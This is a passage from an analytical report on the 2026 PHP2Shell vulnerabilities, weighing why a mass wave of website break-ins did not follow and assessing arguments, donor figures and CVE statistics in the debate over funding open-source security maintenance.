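Whittaker wrote on 30 October that a wave of mass website hacks "was largely averted", and admitted that he had expected one. No such wave was visible in the first nine days, but "averted" also implies that somebody prevented it. He credited this partly to coordinated disclosure and partly to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit, and did not mention the shutdowns.

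There are at least five possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Shutdowns prevented break-ins | Break-ins before the patch at similar sites that stayed open |
| Fast patching prevented them | Many more break-ins at unpatched sites than at patched ones |
| The attack was too hard | Few successes even on unpatched, unfiltered servers with ordinary settings |
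| Filters stopped the attacks | Many successes on unfiltered servers, but few on similar ones behind a filter |
| Break-ins remain undiscovered | Web shells or stolen passwords that come to light months later |

Amazon found that somebody was trying to exploit the flaws before there was a patch. This supports the case for the shutdowns, because a closed site was safe from those attempts. The closures may also have helped indirectly by alerting people who never read security advisories. A shop owner, for example, may well have called her web host after hearing on the news that government sites were down.

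But most PHP sites stayed open throughout those hours, and nobody has reported a break-in at any of them from that time. If a mass attack had been ready, it would have hit these sites. The shutdowns therefore probably didn't prevent a wave of hacking, though they may have prevented a few break-ins.

Fast patching is a more plausible explanation. Whittaker notes that the largest hosts received the fix before the public did. By the time attackers could study the patch, a large part of the web was already protected or soon would be. However, many servers were still unpatched, perhaps half of all PHP systems if Cisco Talos' estimate is roughly right. Attackers sent millions of requests and could have reached many of them, so patching alone doesn't explain why so little happened.

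The difficulty of the attack best explains the first week. GreyNoise's decoys received attempts from 21 October, but the first success came a week later. Karimi saw successes sooner, but only on a server he had made easier to attack. Even the attacker behind the firewall break-ins, who was clearly capable, had prepared settings for 11 versions of the firewall software but fully tested only one. This evidence is weaker because GreyNoise does not say how many of its decoys were vulnerable. If only a few were, most of the 209,276 attempts could never have worked.

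The difficulty of exploiting these flaws protects servers only for a while, as Trail of Bits' private exploit shows. Patching may matter more over the following months, when less skilled attackers get better tools.

The filters are harder to judge. Wordfence's record of no known break-ins at more than 5 million sites could equally be due to its filter or to the difficulty of the attack. Wordfence blocked the attempts before they could run, so nobody knows how many would have worked. Researchers could find out by putting identical unpatched decoy servers on the internet, half of them behind a filter, and comparing the results. The decoys would need several worker processes and ordinary settings.

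Some break-ins have almost certainly gone unnoticed. Dream learned of the firewall campaign only because it found the attacker's files, and on most of those firewalls the attacker had installed a web shell and left. An attacker who only reads a worker's memory leaves even less to find. Still, thousands of hacked websites would be difficult to hide for long, because criminals usually use them, for instance to send spam or redirect visitors. Undiscovered break-ins are therefore more likely to involve a limited number of carefully chosen targets than to be part of a mass attack.

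Amazon advised organisations to check for signs of attack over a period starting no later than 17 October, which includes the days before the shutdowns and the hours when sites were closed. Agencies that collect the results would need to publish the number of servers checked, including those that showed no signs of attack. They should also list separately the sites that stayed open on the night of 20 October. Many of the logs from that night may already be gone, because operators often delete logs after a few weeks.

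## Calls to pay for open-source security

On 23 October, two days after the shutdowns, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) used PHP as his example in arguing that companies should help maintain the open-source software they depend on. Quintin reasons that much of the web runs on open-source code, that only a few people maintain it and that AI has made its flaws easy to find. He wants companies to contribute money and staff. *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), by the anoni.net community, points out that he does not suggest how much money companies should give or how to collect it.

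### How much depends on open-source code

Much of the web runs on open-source code. Besides PHP, Quintin names OpenSSL, which encrypts connections, and SQLite, a small database. Both run on nearly every computer, although most people have never heard of them.

Governments depend on this code too. The European Commission runs 770 websites on Drupal, a PHP application, and they receive 700 million visits a year, according to Bergmann's *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (2026), written for the PHP Foundation seven weeks before the shutdowns. When the German government chose a standard system for its websites, every system on its shortlist was a PHP application. If dependence is a reason to pay, governments have as much reason as the companies Quintin addresses.

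### Who maintains PHP, and who pays them

Elizabeth Barron, the PHP Foundation's executive director, told Reuters that the Foundation had one full-time employee (herself) and 14 contractors, most of them part-time (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says*, The Kathmandu Post, 2026). The board members are unpaid. Quintin's statement that PHP's maintenance depends on "a small number of volunteers" working in their free time was therefore only partly true in October 2026.

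PHP's security team includes both volunteers and developers paid by the Foundation, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). Much of the paid help was new. In May 2026, the Foundation created a separate team to support the security work, and Daubois joined in July.

Quintin's description fits the people who distribute PHP better than those who write it. Ondřej Surý, whose packages many Debian and Ubuntu servers use, is a volunteer. Quintin is also wrong to attribute the reliance on volunteers to PHP being open source. An open-source licence lets anyone use and change the code, but companies can still pay developers to work on it.

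Still, the Foundation has very little money for this work. Bergmann reports that it received $730,534 in contributions in 2025. Split evenly among its present 15 staff and contractors, that would come to just under $49,000 each, with nothing left for other costs. Replacing "volunteers" with "a few mostly part-time contractors" therefore barely weakens Quintin's argument.

The largest donors appear on the PHP Foundation's page on Open Collective, a site where projects collect donations and publish their accounts. These were the top five organisations in late October 2026:

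| Donor | What it is | Total given | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automattic | The company behind WordPress.com | $762,500 | December 2021 |
| JetBrains | A maker of programming tools | $476,670 | November 2021 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | A German public fund for open source | $214,115 | February 2024 |
| Linux Foundation | A nonprofit that supports open-source projects | $183,500 | June 2026 |
| Private Packagist | A service for distributing PHP code | $90,000 | November 2021 |

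Automattic has given about $156,000 a year on average, so the Foundation would have to cut its work noticeably if Automattic stopped paying. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not among the top ten contributing organisations, though they may contribute indirectly, for instance through the Linux Foundation. A company can become a silver sponsor for $12,000. The highest level costs $100,000 a year, and only Automattic and JetBrains were listed at that level.

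On the day of the patches, the Foundation asked for support from companies that build products with PHP, the hosts and distributors that supply it, and governments and other public institutions. On 14 October, Daubois had already asked businesses to become sponsors. He warned that without more money, everyone would face "an increasingly greater risk of exploits". By then the security team had been working on the PHP2Shell fix for two months, but he could not mention this work.

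### How cheap it has become to find flaws

Quintin writes that anyone with moderate technical skill, a few dollars and access to a leading AI model can now find a vulnerability within minutes. His example is a PHP flaw that someone found by asking a model for little more than a bad vulnerability in PHP. This seems to be the search that Chainguard's chief executive described on LinkedIn, but Chainguard already knew that something was coming in PHP. The example therefore shows that a search can be cheap for someone with a hint, which is a narrower claim than Quintin's.

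Quintin also cites the number of new CVEs. The US National Vulnerability Database has recorded about 400,000 since 1988, and he reports 13,000 new ones in October. He calculates that people found 3% of all recorded critical security bugs that month. He expects that by the end of the year, more than a quarter of all known vulnerabilities will be from 2026.

The arithmetic is correct. The October figure was 3.25% of the total, with a week of the month left. The forecast is also plausible. The security firm Brandefense, cited in the anoni.net article, counted 86,533 CVEs published in 2026 by 25 October, compared with 48,151 in all of 2025. If the year continued at its average pace, it would end with about 106,000, or just over 25% of the total. If it continued at October's pace, the share would be about 28%.

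A CVE can describe a minor flaw, so Quintin is wrong to call them all critical. A CVE's date shows when someone recorded a flaw, which may be long after its discovery. The PHP2Shell flaws count towards the 2026 total, although PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of them in 2024. Part of the growth is because organisations have begun to catalogue more flaws and add old ones.

Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. In 2026, up to 23 October, CISA added 272 vulnerabilities to its catalogue of exploited ones, or about three for every thousand new CVEs. Some of the 272 were from earlier years. Operators have more updates to install, but the danger has not necessarily grown at the same rate.

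Quintin says more than 33 million websites still run vulnerable versions of PHP and links to Censys's tracker. The tracker counts services reachable from the internet, not websites, and relies on the version numbers those services report.

Maintainers' experience supports his conclusion better than the CVE totals do. Daubois explains that AI has made security reports much easier to write, but ruling out a false one takes as long as confirming a real one. In mid-October, PHP's security team still had a backlog. Robin Bender Ginn, who heads the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, told Politico, "we're running on fumes", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Lead to Better Funding for Critical Open Source Projects?* (2026). Even if AI finds the flaws almost for free, projects still need people to check and fix them.

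### Would money have brought an earlier fix?

The PHP Foundation blamed the two-year delay on the security team's decision process as well as its lack of resources, which seriously weakens Quintin's argument. The developers had several possible fixes, and a donation would not have helped them choose one. PHP also had some money in 2024, since it had a publicly funded audit and the Foundation was already paying contractors. Quintin mentions that the maintainers could not agree on a fix, but he gives more weight to their failure to find a way to exploit the flaw.

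Money might have helped with that failure. A developer with a few free weeks in 2024 could have tried to build an attack, and a working one would probably have ended the debate, as Calif's did in August 2026. Someone could also have tested each fix on the most popular extensions to find out for the team how much it would break.

But the team needed no extra money to start allowing majority decisions, which it did only after the delay. A larger budget for the Foundation would not necessarily have led to this change, because the security team runs separately from the Foundation, and sponsors who pay for a developer's time can't make the team choose a fix.

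Funding made a clearer difference in 2026, when it let several people work on the fix full time. According to the description of PHP Architect's podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, the Foundation's funding had PHP ready for the flaws. That fairly describes the ten weeks before the release, but not the two years before that.

It is also hard to blame the leak on a lack of money. Better pay for PHP's developers would not have stopped Calif from publishing its video or Chainguard from releasing its images early.

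The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, published advice for policymakers on 3 November that takes some of this into account. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), by Jeff Borek and Mike Linksvayer, recommends paying for audits and the search for flaws, and also for the expertise, testing, maintenance and decision-making that a project needs to deal with what an audit finds. What happened after PHP's 2024 audit supports this recommendation.

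Borek and Linksvayer also insist that vendors, hosts and public institutions must get fixes into the systems they run. OpenSSF had made this its first priority in advice to the US government in 2023. This adds an important point to Quintin's argument, because roughly half of PHP sites run unsupported versions. More money for the PHP Foundation would do little for a shop whose owner has not updated the website since 2019. Borek and Linksvayer see governments as buyers and users of software as well as funders, so a government could start by updating its own websites.

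### Does funding improve security?

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, studied this question two years before the shutdowns. Its paper *O$$ security* (Messieh, 2024) was a proof of concept that looked for a correlation between open-source projects' funding and their security practices. Even a strong correlation would not show that the money improved the practices, because donors may prefer projects that are already well run.

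Projects with good security practices can also release unsafe software. In 2024 the PHP project had a security team and had just gone through an external audit, which would look good in most surveys of security practices, but it still left a known weakness open for two years.

GitHub runs a fund for open-source security, and says that 92% of the 50 projects in the fund's fourth session (46 projects) switched on five basic security features it recommends, according to TechTargetジャパン's *OSSのセキュリティは何から？* (2026). This suggests that support for a specific task can get the task done. But GitHub was reporting on its own programme, and without a comparison group it is impossible to know how many projects would have switched on the features anyway. The features would probably not have prevented PHP2Shell, which came from PHP's error handling.

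A funder with more applicants than money could learn much more by choosing among suitable projects at random. Researchers could then compare how long the funded and unfunded projects take to fix serious flaws.

### What companies and governments have promised

Some of the larger commitments of 2026 came before the shutdowns. In June, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies joined Akrites, a Linux Foundation project to jointly fix flaws in important open-source software. Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, has much the same premises as Quintin's post. Chainguard also joined, four months before its dispute with the PHP Foundation over the embargo. On 25 September, the OpenJS Foundation announced an industry-backed programme to pay for rewards for reporting flaws, CVE handling and support for maintainers.

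The day after the shutdowns, the OpenJS Foundation announced an investment from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which had also paid for PHP's audit. The timing was probably a coincidence, since such agreements take longer than a day. *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* describes research into which Node.js flaws developers could fix in public instead of in secret. That question matters for PHP too, since its embargo failed.

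Chainguard gave the PHP Foundation $50,000 in October, about 7% of what the Foundation received in 2025. It is unclear whether the company paid before or after it published the patched images. It is also unclear how much other companies have pledged since the shutdowns, or whether any government has promised PHP new money.

In *Der Staat fährt schwarz. Oktober 2026 im E-Government-Rückblick*, the German consultant Knebel (2026) compares public bodies to passengers travelling without a ticket, because they use open-source software without paying for its upkeep. He suggests that they buy maintenance through their ordinary contracts, which might make a new government fund unnecessary. He also wants them to list the components in their software, because an agency that doesn't know where it uses PHP can only take its systems offline.

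Germany is already spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a system built on PHP. Bergmann cites this figure alongside the Foundation's income but reasonably draws no conclusion from the two figures, since most of the money pays for moving and rebuilding websites. Even so, 1% of the average yearly spending would be €270,000, more than a third of the Foundation's 2025 income.

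In November, Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation's board said he was "a bit pessimistic" and worried that people would not care enough to act, according to Slashdot. Board members have an interest in attracting donations, but Adermann had also just seen how much the Foundation received in the month when PHP was in the news worldwide.
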